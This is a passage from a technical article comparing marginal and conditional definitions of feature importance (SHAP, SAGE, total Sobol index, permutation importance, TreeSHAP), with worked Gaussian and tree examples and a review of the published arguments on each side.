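# Marginal and conditional feature importance: what each one measures, and how dependence between inputs affects its estimation

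## What it means to leave a feature out

Feature importance scores measure how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model matters. For example, a model that predicts the price of a house might use the house's floor area, number of rooms and neighborhood as features. People compute these scores to inspect models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks, and to learn about the process that produced the data. Most of the scores are based on how much the prediction, or its accuracy, changes when a feature is unavailable.

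Scores based on leaving a feature out can disagree about the same model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and humidity. The forest explains about 90% of the variance on test data. The analyst then computes two standard importance scores and gets two different rankings. Both computations are correct, but each score estimates a different quantity defined on the true distribution of the data, which statisticians call an estimand or target. Targets that agree when features are independent can differ widely when features carry overlapping information.

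### Two ways to average

A function $f$ of three inputs has no value at two inputs, so a prediction "without $X_2$" still requires something in place of $X_2$. The usual solution is to average the predictions over values that $X_2$ might have had. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that SHAP, their widely used method for explaining single predictions, uses averaging because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs.

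Write $S$ for the set of features whose values are known, $\bar S$ for the remaining features, and $x$ for the particular case under study. A value function $v$ assigns a number to every possible $S$. Two definitions dominate the literature. The marginal expectation is

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which holds the known features at $x_S$ and draws the missing ones from their own joint distribution, whatever $x_S$ happens to be. The conditional expectation is

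$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

which draws the missing features from their distribution among cases that share the known values.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows the difference on a small data table. For the marginal expectation, the analyst overwrites the known columns in every row with the values from $x$ and averages the model's output over all the rows. For the conditional expectation, the analyst keeps only the rows that already have those values and averages the output over them. Suppose the model predicts house prices, the floor area is 300 square meters and the number of rooms is missing. The marginal average uses the room counts of every home in the data, including studio apartments, while the conditional average uses only the room counts of homes of about 300 square meters. Rozenfeld notes that some authors call the marginal version interventional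 and the conditional version observational.

The marginal expectation draws the missing features from their joint distribution, so it keeps the dependence among them and breaks only their dependence on the known features. For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and suppose that only some third feature is known. The marginal expectation is then $E[X_1 X_2] = 0.8$, whereas drawing $X_1$ and $X_2$ independently would give 0. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws the missing features independently, and so breaks the dependence among them as well.

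*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, says that the value function is often the most consequential modeling choice, and that its marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are mutually independent. The name of a score does not show which version was used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, then approximate it with the marginal one under the simplifying assumption that the features are independent. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for the conditional version, reports that almost all other packages compute only the marginal version.

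### An example with three features

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how far apart the two can be. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.8, and let $X_3$ be another standard Gaussian, independent of both. The model is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3,$$

and the outcome $Y$ is $f(X)$ plus independent noise with mean zero. The model ignores $X_2$ completely. It also happens to be perfect, in the sense that $f$ equals the regression function $\mu_0$, the true average outcome given all the inputs, so no disagreement below comes from a bad fit. One property of Gaussians does most of the work: given $X_2 = x_2$, the feature $X_1$ has mean $0.8x_2$ and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

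Now take the case $x = (1, 1, 0)$. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so there are 2 units to account for. Suppose that only $X_2 = 1$ is known. The marginal expectation makes no use of that knowledge and stays at 0. The conditional expectation is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, because a high $X_2$ makes a high $X_1$ likely and a high $X_1$ raises the prediction. The value of $X_3$ sits exactly at its mean, so revealing it changes nothing under either definition. That leaves four subsets that matter:

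| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.6 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 2 | 2 |

The whole disagreement comes from a single cell.

### Shapley values

A value function gives one number per subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets, but a user wants one number per feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that three choices define each of 26 published methods: how the method removes features, what model behavior it measures after the removal, and how it combines the results into a score for each feature. The most popular way to combine them comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it jointly.

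Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order, and recording how much $v$ rises when feature $j$ arrives. The Shapley value of $j$ is the average rise over all orders. With $d$ features in the set $D$,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

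Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total, $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every subset to get the same score. The dummy axiom requires a feature that adds nothing to any subset to get a score of zero. Additivity requires that when two value functions are summed, their scores are summed too. Advocates of Shapley values rely heavily on this uniqueness result, but it can't be used to choose between marginal and conditional expectations. Rozenfeld observes that the axioms apply to $v$, not to $f$. One set of scores satisfies them for the marginal value function, and another does for the conditional one.

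SHAP applies the formula to a single prediction. In the example, $X_1$ arrives before $X_2$ in half of the orders and after it in the other half, and the position of $X_3$ is irrelevant. With the conditional values from the table, $X_1$ adds 2 when it comes before $X_2$ and $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$ when it comes after, while $X_2$ adds 1.6 or 0:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 1.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.6) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.8.$$

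Conditional SHAP is therefore $(1.2, 0.8, 0)$. Under the marginal value function, $X_1$ adds 2 in every ordering and $X_2$ adds nothing, so marginal SHAP is $(2, 0, 0)$. Both sets of scores sum to 2, as efficiency requires. Conditional SHAP gives 40% of the credit to $X_2$, which the model does not use. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because adding $X_2$ can change the conditional value function.

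For linear models there are shortcuts. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove that with independent features the Shapley value is $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, the coefficient times the distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP keeps this form for a linear model even when the features are dependent, because the average of a linear function depends only on the means. For conditional SHAP with two correlated standardized features, Rozenfeld gives

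$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2),$$

with $\rho$ for the correlation, and the mirror image for $\phi_2$. Putting in $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\rho = 0.8$ gives $\phi_1 = 2x_1 - 0.8x_2$ and $\phi_2 = 0.8x_2$, which reproduces 1.2 and 0.8. It also shows something the single case hides. At $x = (1, -1, 0)$ the prediction is still 2, but conditional SHAP is now $(2.8, -0.8, 0)$: a low $X_2$ pointed toward a low prediction, and $X_1$ gets extra credit for overturning that.

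### From one prediction to the whole population

A SHAP value belongs to one case and can be negative. Averaged over the population, the SHAP values of each feature in this example come to zero, so they cannot serve directly as a global score. Covert and colleagues instead apply the Shapley formula to predictive accuracy. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses

$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big],$$

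where $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the prediction averaged over the features outside $S$. This $v(S)$ is the amount of error that knowledge of $S$ removes. As with SHAP, the definition uses the conditional expectation and the accompanying algorithm samples from the marginal distribution. The SAGE paper is frank that this changes the target, and its authors encourage work that would make the shortcut unnecessary.

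When no feature is known, the squared error in the example is the variance of $Y$: 4 from the term $2X_1$, 1 from $X_3$, plus the noise, which no feature can remove. Knowing $X_1$ removes 4 and knowing $X_3$ removes 1, under either expectation. The two expectations differ for $X_2$. The marginal average of $f$ is 0 whatever the value of $X_2$, so knowing $X_2$ removes no error, and marginal SAGE is $(4, 0, 1)$. The conditional average is $1.6X_2$, which lowers the error from the $2X_1$ term by 2.56, from 4 to $4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$. So $X_1$ removes 4 when it is added before $X_2$ and 1.44 when it is added after, for an average of 2.72. $X_2$ removes 2.56 when it is added before $X_1$ and 0 when it is added after, for an average of 1.28. Conditional SAGE is therefore $(2.72, 1.28, 1)$. Both versions sum to 5 because they start from the same average prediction and end at the same full model.

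Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, had already derived these conditional scores from a different starting point. They set $v(S)$ to the variance of the conditional expectation of $f$ given $X_S$, which doesn't involve the outcome $Y$. For $f = x_1$ and two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho$, the scores are $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$. The coefficient of 2 multiplies both by 4, which gives 2.72 and 1.28. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also works without $Y$, and measures the squared distance between $f_S$ and the full prediction $f$. When $f$ equals $\mu_0$, leaving out $Y$ doesn't change the scores, because the noise adds the same constant to every loss and cancels.

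### One feature against all the others

Averaging over all orders is expensive, and for some purposes it is beside the point. A simpler comparison removes one feature and keeps every other. With squared error, the resulting target is the total Sobol index,

$$\psi_j = E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X_{-j}])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu_0(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. The left-hand expression is a loss of accuracy, and the right-hand one is the variation in $\mu_0$ that remains once everything but $X_j$ is known. For $X_1$ it equals $4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$. For $X_2$ it is 0 and for $X_3$ it is 1.

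These add up to 2.44 rather than 5. The other 2.56 is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, which is not counted in either feature's total Sobol index. The index is also used in conditional SAGE, which gives $X_1$ a value of 2.72, the average of the 1.44 it adds when it comes last and the 4 it adds when it comes first. Owen and Prieur note that with independent inputs the total Sobol index can never be smaller than the Shapley value. Here it is smaller because the inputs are correlated.

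One way to estimate the index is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which trains a second model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. In the example, the best model without $X_1$ is $g(x) = 1.6x_2 + x_3$, and its mean squared error exceeds that of $f$ by 1.44.

Permutation importance avoids the retraining. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001: shuffle one column of the data, keep the model as it is, and record the rise in loss. After a free shuffle, the model receives a value $X_1'$ with the right distribution but no connection to anything else in the row. The squared error rises by

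$$E\big[(2X_1 - 2X_1')^2\big] = 4 \times 2 = 8.$$

The variance of $X_1$ counts twice here, once because the true value is removed and once because an unrelated value replaces it. A conditional shuffle instead draws $X_1'$ from the distribution of $X_1$ given the other features, so $X_1$ and $X_1'$ share the part that $X_2$ predicts and differ only in the remainder. The rise is then $4 \times 2 \times 0.36 = 2.88$, twice the total Sobol index.

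*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) corrects an earlier theorem by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou that left out this factor of two by equating conditional permutation with dropping the feature. It also shows that if the analyst averages the model's predictions over $n$ conditional draws before computing the loss, the result is $1 + 1/n$ times the total Sobol index. In the example, one draw gives 2.88 and ten give 1.584, and the excess disappears as $n$ grows. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports the same factor and warns that refitting and conditional permutation may give different answers under losses other than squared error.

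In a second paper, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, collect these identities in one theorem. Retraining without the feature, averaging it out conditionally, and halving the conditional permutation score all lead to the same target, although existing taxonomies file them under separate headings. (The theorem's opening line uses the variance of $Y$ where it needs the variance of $\mu_0(X)$. Taken literally, that would add the noise variance to every feature's score.)

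The table lists all the targets for the example. The last column gives their values when the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is set to zero.

| Target | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | With zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP at $(1,1,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Conditional SHAP at $(1,1,0)$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Marginal SAGE | 4 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0, 1) |
| Conditional SAGE | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 | (4, 0, 1) |
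| Total Sobol index | 1.44 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0, 1) |
| Free permutation | 8 | 0 | 2 | (8, 0, 2) |
| Conditional permutation | 2.88 | 0 | 2 | (8, 0, 2) |

Without correlation, $X_2$ carries no information about $X_1$. Its conditional value drops from 1.6 to 0, the variance of $X_1$ given $X_2$ rises from 0.36 to 1, and the population scores all become $(4, 0, 1)$ once the permutation scores are halved. The scores agree partly because the model is additive. If features interact, SAGE and the total Sobol index differ even for independent inputs, because the index includes the whole interaction in the score of each feature involved, while the Shapley formula splits it among them.

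The targets differ most as the correlation approaches 1. Marginal SAGE stays at $(4, 0, 1)$. Conditional SAGE approaches $(2, 2, 1)$, splitting the importance evenly between the first two features because they carry nearly the same information. The total Sobol index approaches $(0, 0, 1)$ because either of those features can be left out with little loss if the other is kept, so an analyst who used only this index might discard both.

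### The fitted model or the regression function

So far $f$ and $\mu_0$ have been the same function, so a score that described the model also described the data. Real models are never perfect, so the model and the data are separate targets. Describing the model means treating $f$ as fixed and known, since an analyst can query it at any input, while describing the data means estimating something about $\mu_0$, which is unknown.

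Suppose a company has deployed $g(x) = 1.6x_2 + x_3$, which omits $X_1$. Marginal SHAP for $g$ at $(1,1,0)$ is $(0, 1.6, 0)$. Shuffling $X_1$ changes none of $g$'s predictions, so the permutation importance of $X_1$ for $g$ is zero. The total Sobol index of $X_1$ is still 1.44, because it measures how much $X_1$ helps to predict $Y$ and does not depend on which model the company deployed. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction in their SAGE paper, between model-based and universal predictive power, and prove that the two coincide under squared error when the model is the regression function.

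Researchers disagree about the model's role in defining importance. The textbook author Christoph Molnar, whom Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote, argues that LOCO is not comparable with permutation methods because retraining shifts the interpretation from one particular model to the learning algorithm. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that fitted models are stand-ins for an unknown data-generating process, so the analyst should first define the target without mentioning any model, then count a model's imperfections as estimation error. Their theorem supports this view for the total Sobol index, since retraining and conditional permutation converge to the same value as the models improve. The view is less helpful to someone who has to account for the decisions of $g$, because they are studying the behavior of $g$ itself, and its distance from $\mu_0$ is not an error to correct.

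The choice also determines how much the analyst must estimate. For a fixed $f$, the marginal expectation requires only averaging predictions over rows of data. The conditional expectation requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which the analyst rarely has, and conditional Shapley values require it for every subset. When the target concerns $\mu_0$, the analyst must estimate the regression function too, and errors in that estimate carry over into the importance score unless the analyst corrects for them, usually with influence functions, which describe how each observation affects the target.

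## The case for marginal expectations

Lundberg and Lee introduced the marginal expectation into SHAP as an approximation to the conditional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal expectation was the right target and that the conditional definition was a mistake. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers, including Aas, Jullum and Løland, from "improving" SHAP with more accurate conditional expectations.

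### Intervening on a model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues credit the main ideas to a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Its leading example is a moving company that screens job applicants with a model. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which of the two the model uses matters legally, because the company might defend using lifting ability as a business necessity. Correlations can't show which one it uses, so the analyst experiments on the model. The model approves 20% of the women. When the analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the number approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, the hiring of women rises by 20%. The model is therefore using lifting ability, even though gender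 also predicts its decisions.

Changing one input at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either input alone makes no difference. In a standard income dataset, Datta and colleagues found that no single input influenced the classification for more than half of 19,537 people. They therefore randomize whole sets of inputs and combine the results with the Shapley formula. As defined in their 2016 paper, the method draws the replaced inputs from their joint distribution, which makes it the marginal expectation, although Covert and colleagues describe it as drawing each input separately.

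Janzing and colleagues restate the reasoning in the causal language of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observing a value from setting it. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ share a cause, someone who observes a high $X_1$ also learns something about $X_2$, but someone who sets $X_1$ by hand does not, because the intervention overrides whatever normally determines $X_1$. Pearl writes $do(X_1 = x_1)$ for setting $X_1$ to $x_1$.

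To apply this to a model, they distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, as when an analyst enters 300 for a home of 300 square meters. But the analyst could also enter 300 for a studio apartment, which would change the prediction but not the apartment. The inputs cause the output, and the true features affect it only through the inputs.

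The derivation then takes three steps. Setting the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$ cuts their link to the true features. The other inputs still equal their true features, which the intervention has not touched, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution. The output is $f$ evaluated at this mixture, and its average is

$$E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

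which is the marginal expectation. Putting $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$ in place of $p(x_{\bar S})$ would give the conditional one. The result holds whatever the causal relations among the true features are. Floor area may cause the number of rooms, the reverse may be true, or the builder's budget may determine both, and the analyst doesn't need to know which.

The formula achieves this generality by describing only how the model's output changes when someone edits the inputs. It doesn't describe how the price of a real house would change if the owner built an extension. The derivation also assumes that a feature's importance is the effect of setting its value. Anyone who accepts this assumption has to accept the marginal expectation, but the derivation doesn't justify the assumption.

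Rozenfeld also argues against the conditional version, on the grounds that with two features, conditional Shapley values average the scores from two opposite causal assumptions. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ comes first and is credited with the full change in the expected output when its value becomes known. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, the order is reversed. In the earlier example, with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$ and a correlation of 0.8, the first assumption gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores of 2 and 0, and the second gives 0.4 and 1.6. Their average is 1.2 and 0.8, which is conditional SHAP. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation, in both directions at once, and is "fundamentally flawed". This seems too strong. Any Shapley value for two players is an average over the two orders in which they can arrive, so the objection only works if each order represents a causal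 claim. An order can also just be the sequence in which someone learns the values.

### Credit for an unused feature

The simplest case in Janzing and colleagues' paper has two binary features. $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $X_2$ always equals $X_1$, and the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. At $x = (1, 1)$ the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½:

| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
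|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores are ½ for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. The conditional score of $X_2$ is $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14$, the same as that of $X_1$, even though the model never uses $X_2$.

Conditional scores can credit unused features in real data too. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on 442 diabetes patients, using the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version of Shapley values still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could lead an auditor to conclude that a model had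 used a forbidden feature when it had not. Defenders of the conditional version reply that an unused feature can carry information about the prediction.

The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the value function (the game), not to $f$, as Janzing and colleagues also point out. In the conditional column above, revealing $X_2$ first raises the value from ½ to 1, so $X_2$ is not a dummy in that game. In the marginal game, a feature that $f$ ignores never changes the value, so the axiom gives it zero credit.

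Conditional scores can likewise fail to reflect other properties of $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ always raises the prediction, but when $y$ goes from 0 to 1 with $x$ fixed at 1, the conditional score of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so conditioning on it raises the expected prediction. The marginal score of $y$ is $y - \tfrac23$, which rises from −0.67 to 0.33, as the prediction does.

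They also report that conditional scores fail to add up when a model is a sum of smaller models, as a collection of decision trees is. This is the unused-feature problem again, because it happens only when the analyst leaves out of each small model the features it doesn't use, an omission that is harmless with marginal expectations. In their example, a rare case has $x = y = 5$, and in all other cases $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. For the rare case, explaining $y^2$ as a function of $y$ alone gives $y$ a score of 22.5, and explaining $x$ as a function of $x$ alone gives $y$ nothing, yet $y$ gets only 13.25 when the model is $y^2 + x$. If both features are included when explaining each model, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

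### The symmetry objection

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference input $x'$, called a baseline, over the marginal expectation. They compare a case with this baseline by setting $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. They prove that the resulting scores, which they call Baseline Shapley, are the only ones that satisfy a list of axioms stated for $f$ itself. Marginal SHAP is the average of these scores over baselines drawn from the data, so it keeps several of the properties, including zero scores for unused features. But it can lose symmetry, the requirement that two inputs with the same role and the same value get the same score.

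Their example is $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. $X_1$ equals 2 with probability $p$, and $X_2$ with probability $q$. At $(2, 2)$ the scores are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second 0.9, although $f$ is symmetric in the two. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional scores are equal, so the objection applies to both.

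Janzing and colleagues answer that the unequal scores are correct, because they explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. A feature at its mean should get no credit for that difference. The mean of $X_1$ is 1.9 and the mean of $X_2$ is 1.1, so a value of 2 is close to normal for $X_1$ but unusual for $X_2$. The game is also not symmetric, since its value is 3.1 when only $X_1$ is known and 3.9 when only $X_2$ is known.

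I think the reply succeeds for scores measured against an average, but some people need a different comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi mention a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives all the credit to features the applicant can change, which an average over the population cannot do.

### What the analyst has to estimate

Marginal scores are also much easier to compute, because they don't require a model of how the features depend on one another. The formula for linear models, $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, uses only the coefficients and the means. Lundberg and Lee note that with a linear model one can skip the averaging and replace each missing feature with its mean.

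Estimating conditional scores from only the rows that match the known values fails with continuous features, because usually no row matches except the case itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that any single known feature then identifies the case, so $v(S) = f(x)$ for every nonempty $S$, and all features get equal scores whatever the model is. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would give all ten features identical scores. Averaging over nearby rows avoids this, but the scores then depend on how wide the neighborhood is, and widths of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different results. The equal scores are a defect of the matching estimator rather than of the conditional target, but every alternative requires some assumption about the feature distribution, and errors in that assumption carry over to the scores.

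Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, which is weaker than their argument. They simulated linear models with three and with ten Gaussian features, then fitted linear models to randomly chosen features from a set of 10,299 smartphone motion recordings, repeating that experiment 1,000 times. In each case they compared the marginal and conditional scores with $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, and the marginal scores came closer. But for a linear model that benchmark is marginal SHAP, so the marginal scores could differ from it only through computational or sampling error. The experiments therefore show how far apart the two targets are but can't determine which one is right.

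The marginal expectation evaluates $f$ at combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 = 1$ in the binary example. A fitted model's predictions may be unreliable there. Rozenfeld accepts this but regards it as a practical problem rather than a conceptual one.

### Decision trees

Many users encounter these questions through TreeSHAP, a family of fast algorithms for models built from decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether the floor area exceeds 100 square meters, and the results determine which leaf provides the prediction. One of TreeSHAP's two versions, the interventional version, computes marginal SHAP by averaging over a background dataset, a sample of rows that the user supplies.

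The path-dependent version needs no background data. Starting at the top of the tree, it follows the matching branch at each split if the feature used there is known. Otherwise, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the result in general approaches neither the conditional nor the marginal expectation, however large the dataset, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as an empirical conditional expectation.

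Their example is a function of two features that equals 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative, 1 when $x_2$ is positive and $x_1$ negative, and 2 when both are positive. Both features are negative in 33% of the data and both are positive in 39%. Only $x_1$ is negative in 27%, and only $x_2$ in 1%. One tree computes this function by asking about $x_2$ first, and another by asking about $x_1$ first. Take a case with $x_1$ negative and $x_2$ positive. Its prediction is 1, against an average of 1.740. Working through the algorithm gives the following values, where the conditional row assumes that the data are spread evenly within each quarter of the plane:

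| Method | Only $X_1$ known | Only $X_2$ known | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The two trees make identical predictions, yet $X_1$ matters more in one and $X_2$ in the other. The middle columns show why. The weights at each split are based only on the training cases that reached it, so they account for earlier splits but not for known features used in later ones. When the tree splits on $x_2$ first, the algorithm therefore uses the marginal value if only $X_1$ is known and the conditional value if only $X_2$ is known. When the tree splits on $x_1$ first, the algorithm does the opposite.

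Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that standard training criteria rate the two first questions almost equally, and training could therefore plausibly produce either tree. The ranking differs for at least 27% of the data. They work at a lender, Discover Financial Services, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent scores, those factors could depend on which of two equivalent trees the lender trained. Marginal scores depend only on the predictions $f$ makes and the distribution of the data.

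Even so, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used in practice, because it is efficient. The running time of the interventional version grows in proportion to the size of the background dataset, but a small dataset makes the scores noisy. Filom and colleagues shorten the computation by using the fact that a tree contributes nothing to the marginal score of a feature it never splits on. A tree that uses 6 of 50 features needs calculations for $2^6$ subsets rather than $2^{50}$. For models built with the CatBoost library, whose trees use the same split at every node on a given level, they derive a formula that computes marginal scores from numbers stored in the trained model, without background data.

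According to its documentation, the tree explainer in the SHAP library defaults to "auto", which selects the interventional version if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise. The documentation cites Janzing and colleagues for the interventional rule and recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. The "auto" setting arrived with version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, and the notes for the 0.53 release candidate list no change to it. Another library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent version. In either library, an analyst who supplies only a tree model gets scores that can depend on how the trees are written.

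## The case for conditional expectations

People who prefer conditional expectations define a feature's importance as how much someone learns about the prediction, or about the outcome, by seeing the feature's value. Jullum and colleagues interpret a conditional Shapley value as roughly how much knowing the feature raises or lowers the prediction. This account involves no changes to the inputs, only learning about them. For example, someone who learns that a house has 300 square meters also revises how many rooms they expect it to have.

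### The best guess from partial information

Suppose someone knows only $X_S$ and has to guess the prediction $f(X)$. Let $g(X_S)$ be any guess they could make, and let $m(X_S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S]$ be the conditional expectation. Writing $f - g$ as $(f - m) + (m - g)$ and squaring gives

$$E\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = E\big[(f(X) - m(X_S))^2\big] + E\big[(m(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because, once $X_S$ is known, $m - g$ is a fixed number and $f - m$ averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g = m$, so the conditional expectation is the best guess under squared error. Covert and colleagues give this proof and a matching one for predicted probabilities. They add that a worse guess would exaggerate how much worse the model performs without the other features.

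The marginal expectation can predict a model's output less accurately than the output's overall mean does. Take $f = 2x_1 - x_2$, with standard Gaussian features whose correlation is 0.8. Always predicting the mean of $f$ gives a mean squared error of 1.8, the variance of $f$. If only $X_2$ is known, the marginal expectation is $-x_2$, with an error of 4. It has the wrong sign because a high $X_2$ usually comes with a high $X_1$, which raises $f$ by more than $X_2$ lowers it. The conditional expectation is $0.6x_2$, with an error of 1.44.

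If $f$ is also the regression function, marginal SAGE gives the two features 2.4 and −0.6, and conditional SAGE gives them 1.44 and 0.36. Removing $X_2$ would make the model less accurate, since its total Sobol index is 0.36, although its negative marginal score suggests the opposite. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found a large negative marginal score in real data. Their neural network classified abalone, a kind of shellfish, as younger or older than the median age, using physical measurements that included four closely related weights and three lengths. Conditional SAGE can be negative for a badly fitted model, but not when $f$ is the regression function, because extra information never makes the best guess worse.

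### What a smaller model would predict

The conditional expectation also connects $f$ to the outcome. If $f$ equals $\mu_0$, then

$$E[\mu_0(X) \mid X_S] = E\big[E[Y \mid X] \mid X_S\big] = E[Y \mid X_S].$$

Averaging $Y$ among cases that share all their features, then averaging the results among cases that share $X_S$, gives the same value as averaging $Y$ directly among cases that share $X_S$. That average is what the best possible model trained on $S$ alone would predict. Real models are imperfect, but conditional averaging doesn't increase their error, because the mean squared distance between $E[f(X) \mid X_S]$ and $E[Y \mid X_S]$ is never larger than the distance between $f$ and $\mu_0$.

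Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. With so few possible combinations, they could estimate the conditional expectations directly from matching rows. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of those forests. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores but differed from its marginal scores. TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal ones.

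For classification, the same reasoning gives SAGE a meaning in information theory. Suppose the loss is log loss, which penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and suppose the model predicts the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Averaging them conditionally gives $p(y \mid x_S)$, the best forecast from $S$. Its expected loss is the entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X_S$ is known. Covert and colleagues conclude that

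$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

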